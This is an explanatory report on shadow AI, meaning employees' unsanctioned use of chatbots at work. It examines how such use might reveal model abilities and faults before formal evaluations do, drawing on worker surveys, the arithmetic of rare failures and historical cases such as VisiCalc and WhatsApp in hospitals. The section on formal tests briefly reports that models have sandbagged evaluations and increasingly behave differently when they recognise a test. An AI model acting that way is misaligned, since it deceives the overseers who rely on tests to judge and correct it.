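# What unsanctioned AI use reveals about model abilities and failures before formal tests do

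## What is unsanctioned AI use, and why might it show what tests miss?

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval or knowledge. In a typical case, an employee with a report due pastes notes into a public chatbot such as ChatGPT, using a free account, and edits the output. The name comes from shadow IT, the older term for any technology that people use for work without their IT department's approval, such as a private file-sharing account or a server that a developer set up secretly.

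Most writing on unsanctioned AI use, or shadow AI, treats it as a security problem because company data leaves with the documents workers paste in. This use may also reveal what AI models can do and where they fail. Workers in nearly every trade try new models on real tasks, while researchers test them on much smaller sets of prepared tasks. A worker may therefore discover an ability or a failure before a researcher does. The value of informal use as an early signal depends on how often that happens and whether anyone else hears about it.

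### Who uses what, and under which rule

*Shadow IT*, 2023 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the use of unapproved technology to employees who cannot get a job done with the tools they have, and rarely to malice. In September 2026 the agency extended the idea to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* defines shadow AI as AI technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes. This definition covers several situations that people often conflate, though an outsider can learn different things from each.

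Some employees break their employer's ban on public chatbots, or its limits on what may be entered into them. They have a reason to keep quiet, so what they discover tends to go no further. Others break no rule because none exists. The law firm CMS notes that shadow AI often arises where the employer has no AI policy, and in KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a worldwide survey with the University of Melbourne, only about two in five employees reported any policy or guidance on generative AI. Employees without a policy have less to hide, but they may also have nobody to tell.

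Workers may use personal AI accounts despite a ban, in the absence of any rule, or with a manager's tacit approval, so a personal account does not show whether the use was permitted. The employer sees little or nothing of a conversation on a personal account, while the AI company can store it and analyse it in bulk with everyone else's. Such records, which software collects automatically as people use a product, are called usage telemetry. Analysts use them to calculate, among other things, an occupation's observed exposure, which is the share of its tasks for which the records already contain AI use.

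The KPMG researchers asked employees separately whether they had broken a policy, whether they had used AI without knowing if it was allowed, and whether their tools were free public ones, paid public ones or supplied by their employer. Readers need to know which of these questions a percentage for "shadow AI" comes from before they can interpret it.

Some AI use is hard to classify because the tool is approved but the use is not. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services, who described staff using approved software, on data they were entitled to see, for purposes nobody had assessed. Vendors had also switched on AI features in products the organisations already owned. As a source of information about models, such use is equivalent to shadow AI, because the employer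 knows no more about the results than if the employee had used a private account.

### What a formal test measures

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a score, used to compare models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. These results all depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort needed to make a model show an ability it has. A model that answers a bare question badly may do well once it can run code, consult documents and try again.

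*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, concludes that a claim about a model is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the result. The audit cites evidence from METR, an organisation that tests how well models carry out tasks on their own, that changing the elicitation method shifted results on certain tasks far more than changing the model version did.

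Testers know about this problem and try to correct for it. Guidelines from METR (2024) tell them to aim for the abilities that a plausible amount of further work would bring out. METR (2024) also made rough estimates of how much modest extra effort would add, in experiments with agents (programs in which a model takes actions step by step) built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Those models are long obsolete, but the suggested remedy of adding a safety margin to the measured score is still instructive. A tester who adds one accepts that the score is too low by an unknown amount.

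Extra effort on a test does not help with tasks that nobody thought to include. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that AI has so many uses that it is very hard to design tests that anticipate every failure. They also stress that results depend heavily on the particular examples and prompts, which makes it difficult to prove that a model *cannot* do something. In some experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

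Tests can also overstate what a model can do. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization, and most developers do not track or disclose this contamination. Multiple-choice formats let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Laboratory tasks are also tidier than real ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to do significant work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

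The review's most telling example of a failure that tests missed involves models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models and so gave little sign of the problem. Two other problems have grown as models have improved. A benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the maximum, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

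People phrase requests differently, misread answers and use tools for purposes nobody intended. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) call this variability "user entropy" and argue that benchmarks should measure it instead of removing it as noise. They compare present practice to a clinical trial with no surveillance of the drug after it goes on sale. By this analogy, a report from one workplace is like a medical case report, which can reveal a side effect but not how common it is. Usage telemetry is closer to surveillance in scale, but a log of conversations doesn't show what the user did with the answer.

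### Why informal use might come first, and why it might not

Informal use is varied as well as large in scale. The Australian interviewees described use among operational staff, office workers, developers, managers and system administrators, for jobs that included interpreting regulations, summarising spreadsheets, debugging code and, in a few cases, building private search systems over internal documents. No test author would assemble that mix of users and tasks. These users can also adopt new tools faster than their employers. One interviewee worked to five-year planning cycles, which leave little room for a new technology, whereas anybody with a phone can open a public chatbot right away.

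Unsanctioned use also draws on workers' expertise. An engineer who has written the same kind of compliance report for ten years can tell a good draft from a merely fluent one without a marking scheme. She will supply context, rephrase the request and try again, which amounts to free elicitation by someone who knows what a right answer looks like.

That argument works only if users check the output. In the KPMG survey, two-thirds of employees admitted to having relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. Careful users can be wrong too, because they never see the same task done without AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was making them more productive when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex coding tasks. Coding tools have improved greatly since, but the programmers misjudged their own speed, and better tools would not obviously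 fix that.

Informal use also leaves a poor record. A worker who gets nonsense from a chatbot closes the window and does the job by hand, and nobody records the attempt. Successes are remembered as anecdotes, with no count of how many attempts were made. Secrecy makes the record worse, and the NCSC warns that if an organisation punishes people for shadow IT, their colleagues will stop mentioning their own. For detection, the Australian operators relied mainly on software that watches for sensitive data leaving the network. That software cannot detect a chatbot's wrong answers, so the interviewees' reports that they had seen no serious harm are weak evidence that the models were performing well.

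The same caution applies to their belief that nobody was running unapproved agents. Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI* that an employer would struggle to know this, because encrypted network traffic doesn't show which program opened the connection, and a home-made script of a few dozen lines has no installer that would appear in an inventory.

Everyday use is also a limited guide to ability, because it shows only the abilities people draw on. The gap between what a model can do and what people use it for is called the capability overhang. The Australian interviewees mostly described drafting, summarising and looking things up. Such tasks would not reveal that a model can prove a theorem, however many people used it for them.

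### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

For failures, scale gives informal use an advantage that a short calculation makes plain. Suppose a behaviour turns up with probability *p* each time somebody uses a model. The chance that a single use passes without it is 1 − *p*. If the uses are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one appearance is the remainder:

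P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 items has about a 1% chance of showing it at least once. In a million conversations, it would be expected to appear ten times, and the chance of at least one appearance exceeds 99.99%. Even if a test of 1,000 items shows no failures, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the rate in this example.

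These sizes are realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models' traffic at billions a day. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 queries would appear about 10,000 times in every billion.

A single *p* for all uses is a simplification. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability, so that P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), because a few queries often account for much of the risk. If a model misreads one obscure customs form one time in a hundred, and the form comes up in one conversation in a thousand, the average failure rate across all conversations is again one in 100,000. A benchmark with no customs forms will never find the fault, however long it is. A customs clerk who asks about the form every working day has a 63% chance of meeting the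 fault within 100 working days.

Evaluators can learn more from a small test than the simple formula suggests. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if most of its answers were harmless, and extrapolated from the few riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method helps with behaviours that testers already suspect and can define, but it would not have led them to include the customs form in the test.

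A fault that appears in use reveals nothing until somebody notices it. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault appears in one in 100,000 conversations, that one in ten users who meet it recognise it, and that one in ten of those tell somebody who can act. Only one conversation in ten million then leads to a useful report. The chance of at least one such report is about 10% after a million conversations, and it takes some 30 million to reach 95%. The real fractions must vary a great deal with the fault. Anyone can look up a citation and find that it does not exist, but several people may read a slightly wrong figure in a smooth summary without noticing the error.

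### How to judge an early signal

Lead time is the time between the first informal sighting of an ability or fault and its first formal measurement or confirmation. It is negative when the test comes first. Researchers can calculate it only for sightings that somebody later confirmed, so a list of well-known early discoveries leaves out the rumours that nobody confirmed.

Hit rate, the share of real abilities or faults that a channel picks up, guards against that kind of selective memory. It is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of what a model can do or how it fails. An investigator has to start from a known list, such as the faults a developer eventually confirmed, and check what share of them users had reported beforehand.

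A false alarm is a reported ability or fault that turns out not to exist. False alarms also increase with the number of conversations. If users send in mistaken reports at a rate of one per 100,000 conversations, then in the illustration above a million conversations would bring, on average, ten false alarms and 0.1 genuine reports. People reading the reports would need a quick way to reproduce the claimed faults, or they would soon stop reading.

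Abilities and failures need to be assessed separately because a single example means something different for each. One confirmed failure shows that the failure can happen, and if it caused harm or nearly did, it is an incident that may justify immediate action. One striking success shows much less, since the model may succeed only once in fifty attempts and the user may have shown colleagues only that one. Overlooking a failure can let it keep causing harm, while wrongly crediting a model with an ability can lead someone to give it work it cannot do.

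## How common is unsanctioned AI use at work, and what is it used for?

Published estimates of unsanctioned AI use at work range from about a fifth of workers to about two-thirds, and a few are higher. Much of the variation arises because researchers asked different groups different questions, and because some reported a percentage of AI users that readers mistook for a percentage of all workers.

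### What each survey counted

The two-thirds figure comes from PagerDuty, a company that sells software for handling IT failures. In April 2026, Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office professionals in four countries for PagerDuty, excluding IT staff and anyone whose employer had less than $500 million in annual revenue. The title of PagerDuty's press release, *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work*, is misleading. The 66% is the share of respondents who had used a tool they believed company policy did not allow, among those who had ever used AI for work. The news site TechRadar reported the figure as two-thirds of office workers, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, described the use as secret. However, 48% of those who had used such tools reported receiving a warning or facing some other formal consequence,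 so the use was often not secret.

PagerDuty's 66% is a share of AI users, so estimating the share of all workers requires multiplying it by the proportion who use AI. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from an American association of HR professionals, puts that proportion at 41%, and a Deloitte survey of British workers found 63%. That would make PagerDuty's figure equivalent to between 27% and 42% of all workers. This estimate is rough, because staff at very large companies may not behave like everyone else.

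Deloitte's survey of 25,000 people (Williams, 2026, *South West Gen AI Survey 2026*) found that 31% were using generative AI without their employer's knowledge (Woollacott, 2026, *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying*). Woollacott's wording also leaves it unclear whether this is 31% of everyone surveyed or 31% of the 63% who have used AI for work. The share of British workers using AI without their employer's knowledge would be nearly a third on the first reading and about a fifth on the second.

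In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), 34% of the professionals surveyed, in fields such as law, tax and finance, said they used AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned. Among government professionals the share was 27%, according to Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026). Lenovo, the computer maker, found that between a fifth and a third of workers used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.

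In KPMG's 2025 survey of 48,000 people, cited by Canale and Soulis, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. Employees can break policy with an approved tool, for instance by giving it a confidential file, so the figure covers more than shadow AI. It also excludes shadow AI where the employer has no policy against it.

Survey questions about who supplies the tool produce some of the highest figures but reveal the least about whether employers permit its use. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a May 2026 poll in which 76% of employees had used personally sourced AI tools for work. But 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, so many of them had nothing else to use. Deloitte Ireland (2026) likewise found that 65% used free tools or paid for their own, while the share of companies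 encouraging generative AI had nearly doubled in a year, to 46%.

According to Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, but 51% did so every week. Ricoh, which sells digital workplace services, put monthly use at 45% in its autumn 2026 survey, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026). The summary above Hale's (2026) TechRadar article on the same survey, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, rounds this up to half.

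Unapproved AI use is not always hidden from managers. In an August 2025 survey of American workers by the news site Cybernews, 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved, but 57% said their direct manager knew about it and supported it, MarketingProfs reports.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, 2025–26 | 6,000 employees of large organisations, 12 countries | AI use outside the IT department's control | 20–33% |
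| Deloitte UK, 2026 | 25,000 British workers | Use without the employer's knowledge | 31% |
| Thomson Reuters, 2026 | 1,816 professionals, 62 countries | Tools the organisation has not sanctioned | 34% (government: 27%) |
| KPMG, 2025 | 48,000 people worldwide | Use that broke the employer's policy | 44% |
| Ricoh, 2026 | Workers | Non-approved tools, at least monthly | 45% |
| Cybernews, 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | Tools the employer has not approved | 59% |
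| PagerDuty, 2026 | 1,250 office staff of very large companies, 4 countries | Tools believed to be forbidden, among AI users | 66% |
| Microsoft | UK employees | Unapproved consumer tools, ever | 71% |
| HCAMag, 2026 | 1,020 employees | Personally sourced tools | 76% |

Many of the surveys' sponsors sell products or services that address unsanctioned AI use. Microsoft sells Copilot, an approved alternative to the consumer tools it warns about. Butler, writing for Thomson Reuters, recommends "fiduciary-grade tools", and Thomson Reuters sells software to lawyers, accountants and governments. KPMG and Deloitte advise companies on AI. Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* is a press release on its survey that also advertises a managed security service. According to its text, at most a third of employees use AI outside the IT department's oversight, and 70% is the share of employees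 who use AI every week.

A commercial motive doesn't make survey answers false, but it does affect which numbers make headlines and how others repeat them. Butler cites a figure of 43% from a law firm and a software maker as evidence that unapproved AI use is widespread. ASIS's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* traces the figure to a poll of 6,500 people by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the firm CybSafe. In that poll, 43% had given AI tools sensitive workplace information without their employer's knowledge, but the figure doesn't show whether the tools were approved.

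The surveys that don't ask about rules, payment or lifetime use agree fairly well. Roughly a fifth to a third of workers use AI that their employer hasn't approved or doesn't know about, with higher shares among office staff at large companies. Ricoh's 45% and Cybernews's 59% are above that range. Workers may hide their use, which would make all of these figures too low, but online panels probably attract people who are comfortable with new software, which would make them too high.

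### Nine companies in ten

A 2025 MIT study found that employees in over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The 90% figure is widely quoted and is higher than any in the table. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. Publicly disclosed projects would contain little information about employees' private AI use, so the 90% figure presumably rests on what the representatives and leaders believed about their staff.

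The 90% figure is also a share of companies, and a company counts if some of its employees use personal tools. If, for illustration, every company had 1,000 employees and each independently used a personal AI tool with probability *q*, the chance that a company had at least one user would be 1 − (1 − *q*)^1000, which reaches 90% when *q* is only 0.23%. In companies of 100 people, *q* would have to be about 2.3%. The MIT researchers wrote of regular use and probably had many more users in mind, but the 90% figure would be the same whether 2% or 80% of workers used personal tools.

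Since 40% and 90% add up to 130%, at least 30% of companies had both an official subscription and employees who kept using their own tools.

The study also concluded that shadow AI often brought a better return on investment than formal projects and "reveals what actually works". But the return on a personal account is a weak guide to what a model can do. A subscription costs a few dollars a month and a corporate AI project can cost far more, so saving a little time is enough to make the subscription the better investment.

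### What workers at 27 infrastructure operators did with it

Interviews give more detail about what people use the tools for. For their study of Australian infrastructure operators, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues spoke to 32 people in 27 interviews between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations supplied water and sewerage services, ten supplied energy and seven were in communications. Eighteen of the interviewees were executives or senior managers, seven led digital, data or AI work, and seven worked in governance, IT architecture, AI support and security. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered the unsanctioned AI use that interviewees had seen or suspected, the risks it raised and how the organisation responded.

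Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. The exception had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. One interviewee put usage at "close to 80 or 90% of people", but this was an impression rather than a count. Senior people see the rules and the monitoring software but not everything staff do, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed very local habits among frontline staff.

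Drafting was the most common use. Staff wrote and edited reports, emails, regulatory text, slides and training materials with AI, often to get an initial structure. They also used it for background research on regulations, market conditions and technical subjects. One interviewee described a ten-page research report written with Google's Gemini. Most of those who used AI for code did so occasionally and not for production systems.

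Interviewees mentioned ChatGPT more than any other tool. Staff favoured Claude for code, Gemini for research, Canva for presentations and NotebookLM for training materials. Several employers had introduced Microsoft Copilot as an approved substitute, but people kept using the public tools alongside it.

No interviewee reported unapproved agents, though employers have trouble seeing those. One summed up the activity as "It's just chat". Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which half of the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that connects AI models to other tools and data. Some of these servers were missing from the company's inventory. Software developers may therefore be well ahead of the typical water utility employee in connecting AI to other tools. Deloitte found that 44% of British workers had used AI to automate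 part of their job, often without their employer's knowledge. This does not contradict the interviews, because automating part of a job could mean anything from saving a prompt to running an agent overnight, but it suggests that shadow AI will soon go beyond chat.

Writing is also the most common use in larger surveys. Among the British employees Microsoft surveyed, 49% had used consumer AI assistants to draft or answer workplace messages.

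### Ordinary usefulness

Most shadow AI use is therefore good evidence that AI helps with ordinary work. People seldom keep paying for something that doesn't help them, and Deloitte found that 17% of British workers spend their own money on at least one generative AI tool for work, £958 million in total.

Workers may still misjudge how much AI helps. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports that more than half the respondents to a 2026 survey by TrustedTech, an IT company, said AI saved them at least three hours a week. But a worker doesn't know how long a colleague spent correcting her draft. Emmanuelle Vaast, dean of McGill University's management faculty, told Canadian HR Reporter that faster work by one person often creates checking and reworking for others.

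Such use provides little evidence about the hardest things the newest models can do, since chatbots could draft a passable email years ago. A preference for an outside tool isn't evidence of a stronger model either. One Australian employer told staff who wanted ChatGPT or Claude that they could switch on some of the same models inside Copilot, so those staff may have disliked the approved product's interface rather than its models.

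The dispute over prevalence therefore matters less for early warning than it seems to. Suppose that either 20% or 66% of a million workers use AI without approval. If one user in a thousand tries a task that earlier models could not do, 200 or 660 people could discover a new ability. Those numbers would be ten times higher if the rate were one in a hundred and ten times lower if it were one in ten thousand, and none of these surveys measured that rate. Asking workers what they have recently started delegating to AI would reveal more about models than another estimate of how many people use them.

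### Who uses it, and why

TrustedTech's researchers found that 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, against 31% of employees below that level. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that Cybernews found the same pattern more strongly, with 93% of executives and senior managers using unapproved tools, although its survey covered only about 1,000 people, which limits how many executives it could include. Younger people, however, are more likely to use generative AI of any kind. In Deloitte Ireland's survey, 83% of Gen Z respondents used it, against 33% of baby boomers. Senior staff probably lead in unapproved use because they have more freedom to ignore the rules, rather than because they are keener on the technology.

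Senior people's unsanctioned AI use is useful as an early signal because they know what good work in their field looks like and can act on what they learn. But many of them now manage work instead of doing it, so a customs clerk filling out an obscure form is more likely than her director to discover a specific fault in a model.

Workers mostly use unsanctioned AI for speed and convenience. In Ricoh's survey, 53% blamed the extra work and friction that approved tools create, and 44% of PagerDuty's respondents had used AI to get around the limits of company-approved tools. According to TechRound, the recruitment firm SThree found that 39% of British technology workers relied on unauthorised AI to speed up tasks and that 17% would struggle to meet deadlines without it. Habit also plays a part, as 89% of AI users in PagerDuty's survey had brought to work a tool they first used in their private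 lives.

The Australian interviewees added reasons particular to large, regulated organisations. Some internal databases dated from the 1980s, and staff turned to outside tools when the approved ones could not handle their data. Nobody had budgeted for approved licences. Executives who talked up AI led staff to think experiments were welcome, even where the rules had not been updated. Some staff did not know the rules, and in TrustedTech's survey, 14% of employees used AI tools without knowing whether their employer had approved them.

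### What people keep to themselves

In the KPMG survey, 61% of employees had avoided revealing that they had used AI. When PagerDuty asked AI users why they would hide their use, a third named scrutiny from managers, 30% named restrictive policies or the judgement of coworkers, and 29% were unsure whether it was allowed. Another 29% would not hide it. According to Help Net Security, some decision-makers may avoid approved platforms because those platforms record who used them. The site also notes that people whose reputation rests on their knowledge have more to lose by being seen to use AI.

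Workers probably don't hide their AI use at random, so the reported cases are likely to be a distorted sample as well as a smaller one. Deloitte found that many British workers kept quiet because they feared their managers would conclude that AI could do their jobs. That fear is strongest when the AI has done the job well. An employee who got a mediocre summary has less reason to hide it than one who finished two weeks' work in an hour. TechRadar's *Nearly a third of AI users are hiding it from their employers* opens with a worker in the latter position asking whether to tell the boss.

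In Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 survey of 31,000 people, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Employers therefore hear less about AI use on these tasks, which are the most likely to show something new about a model.

Workers who hide their AI use from an employer may still tell friends, post anonymously or answer a pollster, and the AI company has its own record of the conversation. Several of the Australian operators chose to monitor public AI tools and talk to the people using them instead of banning them, because they expected a ban to push the use onto personal phones, where they couldn't see it. Even so, one interviewee's organisation didn't find out about the private search systems its employees had built until the builders wanted to share them with colleagues.

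## What did earlier unapproved technology at work reveal, and how soon?

Employees brought unapproved technology to work long before chatbots existed. Their use of personal computers and messaging apps showed fairly early what they wanted. The errors in their spreadsheets and the patient data in their messages were discovered later, mostly by outsiders.

### Personal computers on department budgets

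In the late 1970s, large companies usually kept their computers in a central department that ran the machines and wrote the programs. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, let managers who couldn't program lay out a budget on a screen, change one figure and immediately see the new totals. *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Levy, 1984) recounts that Dan Bricklin had the idea in a Harvard Business School classroom in spring 1978. The program went on sale for the Apple II in October 1979, according to ITPro's *30 years of the spreadsheet*.

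InformationWeek's *Apple II* reports that many people bought the computer themselves to use at their jobs. *VisiCalc 1979*, a first-hand account by one of the people who sold the program, describes a visit to Tandy, which made a rival computer, the TRS-80. A few of Tandy's managers had Apples on their desks, bought specifically to run VisiCalc.

*Personal Computers in the I.S. Strategy* (1982), a report by the research firm INPUT, measured the spread of personal computers through 185 interviews that summer. More than three-quarters of the departments had installed their first personal computer within the previous twelve months, and only 7% had been using one for over two years. The central computing department provided 8% of the money spent. Most of the rest came from general departmental budgets, which made it hard for anyone at the centre to see how much the company was buying. Only about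 one user in five looked to the central department for help. These purchases were shadow IT because the computing specialists had not signed for them, even though a department head often had.

Companies in Europe seem to have reacted quickly. Seabrook (1984), in *Managing the Microcomputer in Business*, examined 38 large organisations in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Sweden. After a few pioneers bought their own machines, central departments wrote their first policies, typically between mid-1981 and mid-1982. This was less than three years after VisiCalc went on sale, and probably much less after the first purchases in each firm. In the United States, by Seabrook's account, central staff had dismissed the machines as insignificant and by 1984 had only recently changed their minds. The comparison may make the Europeans look better than they were, because Seabrook relied on executives'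 descriptions of their own organisations for Europe and largely on published articles for the United States.

The unofficial machines were a better guide than the official plans to what managers would do with a computer. More than three-quarters of INPUT's departments used VisiCalc or something like it, while fewer than a third had a word-processing package. Seabrook found that most of the work done on the machines was new and replaced nothing on the central computers. Meanwhile, central departments were testing links between the small machines and the big ones, though many admitted they didn't know what the links would be for.

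Early use was also narrower than what followed. Seabrook describes an "18-month effect", in which people began with familiar tasks and new applications multiplied only later. If the same holds for AI, the drafting and summarising that dominate shadow AI today are a poor guide to what the same workers will do with it in two years.

Departmental buyers were right that managers wanted computers, but their purchases were a much less reliable guide to which product would win. Apple machines made up about half of those INPUT found in 1982. Commodore had 22% of the western European market that year, and Seabrook expected its share to fall to 9% by 1984. Many firms that had written their first policies around Apples and Commodores rewrote them between March and September 1983, mostly to favour the IBM PC. By then or soon afterwards, 18 of the 38 organisations had standardised on the IBM machine alone,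 although many people thought it technically inferior. The construction company George Wimpey had found so little on the market in 1981 that it decided to assemble its own computers, and it had 150 in use by early 1984.

### Messaging apps in hospitals

InformationWeek calls the Apple II the original "bring your own device" product. That phrase became common decades later, when employees began using their own smartphones, and the consumer apps on them, for work. In hospitals, the app was often WhatsApp, which launched in 2009.

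Researchers were slow to measure how far messaging apps had spread among clinicians. Nine years after WhatsApp's launch, *The Use of Communication Apps by Medical Staff* (Nikolic, Wickramasinghe and colleagues, 2018) found no data on how widely Australian clinicians used such apps. In a survey of Israeli hospital staff, *When practice outpaces policy*, nearly 99% exchanged clinical information through WhatsApp. Of the respondents, 79% used it to ask colleagues clinical questions, 72% to share work-related images and 48% to send laboratory results. They rated their overall professional use as only moderate, at 2.9 on a five-point scale, so the 99% includes many occasional users.

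Doctors' use of consumer messaging apps revealed that hospitals had no quick way for a team spread over several wards to talk. *A survey of mHealth use from a physician perspective*, which covers paediatric emergency doctors in Britain and Ireland, reports that doctors chose the apps because they were convenient and there was no alternative, and that they knew about the security concerns. Some hospitals banned the apps outright, but guidance for Britain's National Health Service allowed them where no secure app was available. That guidance follows EU data protection rules that took effect in 2018, so it came roughly nine years after WhatsApp launched. The National Trauma Network later approved WhatsApp.

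Supplying an approved tool did not end unapproved use either. Corbett, Chapman and colleagues (2019) surveyed two groups of Irish hospital doctors for *Effects of Introducing a Secure Web-based Messenger Application for Communication*. The second group had received data protection training and a more secure app. Most of the 68 doctors who answered across the two groups used WhatsApp.

Researchers discovered the apps' main fault, the exposure of patients' data, by examining the messages rather than from the doctors' own accounts. *The use of communication applications in orthopaedics*, a review of studies on surgeons, describes one study in which 28% of messages contained data that could identify a patient. In the same study, 65% of the clinicians did not know the data policies, and half let other people use their phones. The clinicians also rated WhatsApp 9.1 out of 10 for usefulness. Doctors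 could judge the app's usefulness well, but a privacy breach does the sender no immediate harm, and the patient rarely hears of it.

### Errors in working spreadsheets

INPUT called VisiCalc users' satisfaction "astonishingly high" and attributed it partly to ownership, since people overlooked defects in systems they had built that they would have complained about in anything the central department supplied. In 1982, INPUT's analysts warned that users might repeat the mistakes of the previous generation of programmers by keeping too few standards and too little documentation, and that differences between two departments' figures might go unnoticed for a long time. The warning came from people who remembered what had gone wrong with mainframes, not from the spreadsheet users, who had raised no alarm.

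The first study of spreadsheet errors appeared in 1987, about eight years after VisiCalc came out. *Considering Functional Spreadsheet Operator Usage Suggests the Value of Example Driven Modelling* (2008) recounts that Brown and Gould, working for IBM, asked nine experienced spreadsheet developers to build several spreadsheets from scratch. Of those spreadsheets, 44% contained errors such as mistyped formulas. Brown and Gould had already noticed that business use was growing fast and had come across suggestions that spreadsheets might contain errors. Some informal suspicion therefore came before the test, but nobody seems to have recorded when it began.

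A laboratory exercise might exaggerate the problem, because people take more care with a budget they have to defend, so auditors went on to examine spreadsheets in daily use. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) summarises spreadsheet researcher Ray Panko's tally of 13 studies between 1995 and 2004. Of the 88 spreadsheets examined, 94% contained at least one error. In the 43 for which auditors counted cells, the average error rate was 5.2% of cells. The auditors were typically outsiders, according to *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (2010). Since these were working spreadsheets, the people who relied on them had missed the errors.

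A later audit by Powell and co-authors, also described in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, covered 50 spreadsheets from organisations that included a bank, a college and two consulting companies. It found faults in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas, or about 4,850 cells. People copy formulas across rows and columns, so one mistake affected ten cells on average. The spreadsheets therefore contained roughly 480 separate mistakes, or nearly ten each.

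Even a low error rate makes a large spreadsheet unreliable. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) calculates the chance that a spreadsheet contains at least one error from its error rate and its number of distinct formulas. At an error rate of 1%, a spreadsheet with 300 distinct formulas has a 95% chance of containing an error. At 0.38%, the lowest rate in the field audits the paper cites, the chance is still 68%. The same equation gives the chance that a rare model fault appears at least once in a given number of conversations.

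It is less clear how much the errors matter. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand found in 1997 that 91% of the spreadsheets it examined had a bottom-line value off by at least 5%. In the same paper, two auditors put "show stopper" errors at only about 5%. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), researchers examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, discussed every suspicious cell with the spreadsheet's builder, and measured what changed when they corrected it. Bad habits, such as typing numbers directly into formulas, were widespread, but many errors had little or no effect and devastating ones were rare. The researchers offered these conclusions as hypotheses. Differences between the samples probably explain part of the disagreement, since firms tend to call in auditors for large models that somebody is already worried about.

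The measured error rate also depended on how thoroughly people checked. Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) covers seven field audits that together found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. Most of the older audits used methods that would have missed the majority of errors, and the more recent ones found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets. If professional auditors could miss that many, the lack of error reports from ordinary users was no evidence that their spreadsheets were correct.

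Users also had trouble spotting errors. According to *Correctness is not enough*, most spreadsheets are neither specified nor auditable. With no written record of what a sheet should calculate, users can't check its answer, and a wrong total looks just like a right one.

The cases can be compared, but the lags in the table are upper limits. They start from the day each product went on sale, because nobody recorded the first unapproved use.

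| Technology | Launch | What unapproved use made visible | First organised response or measurement | Lag, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers, large European firms | October 1979 (VisiCalc) | Managers wanted to do their own calculations | Company policies, mid-1981 to mid-1982 | Under 3 years |
| Personal computers, US firms | October 1979 (VisiCalc) | The same | Central departments take notice, about 1984 | 4 to 5 years |
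| WhatsApp, British hospitals | 2009 | Staff needed fast group messages | Guidance under the 2018 data rules | About 9 years |
| Errors in spreadsheets | October 1979 (VisiCalc) | Very little | Laboratory study, 1987 | About 8 years |

### Lead users

Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, developed a theory of why some users, whom he calls lead users, are worth watching. Von Hippel and Urban (1988) define lead users as people or firms that have needs the rest of the market will have months or years later and that stand to gain a great deal from a solution. An example is a factory that badly needs a process improvement that many manufacturers will need in two years.

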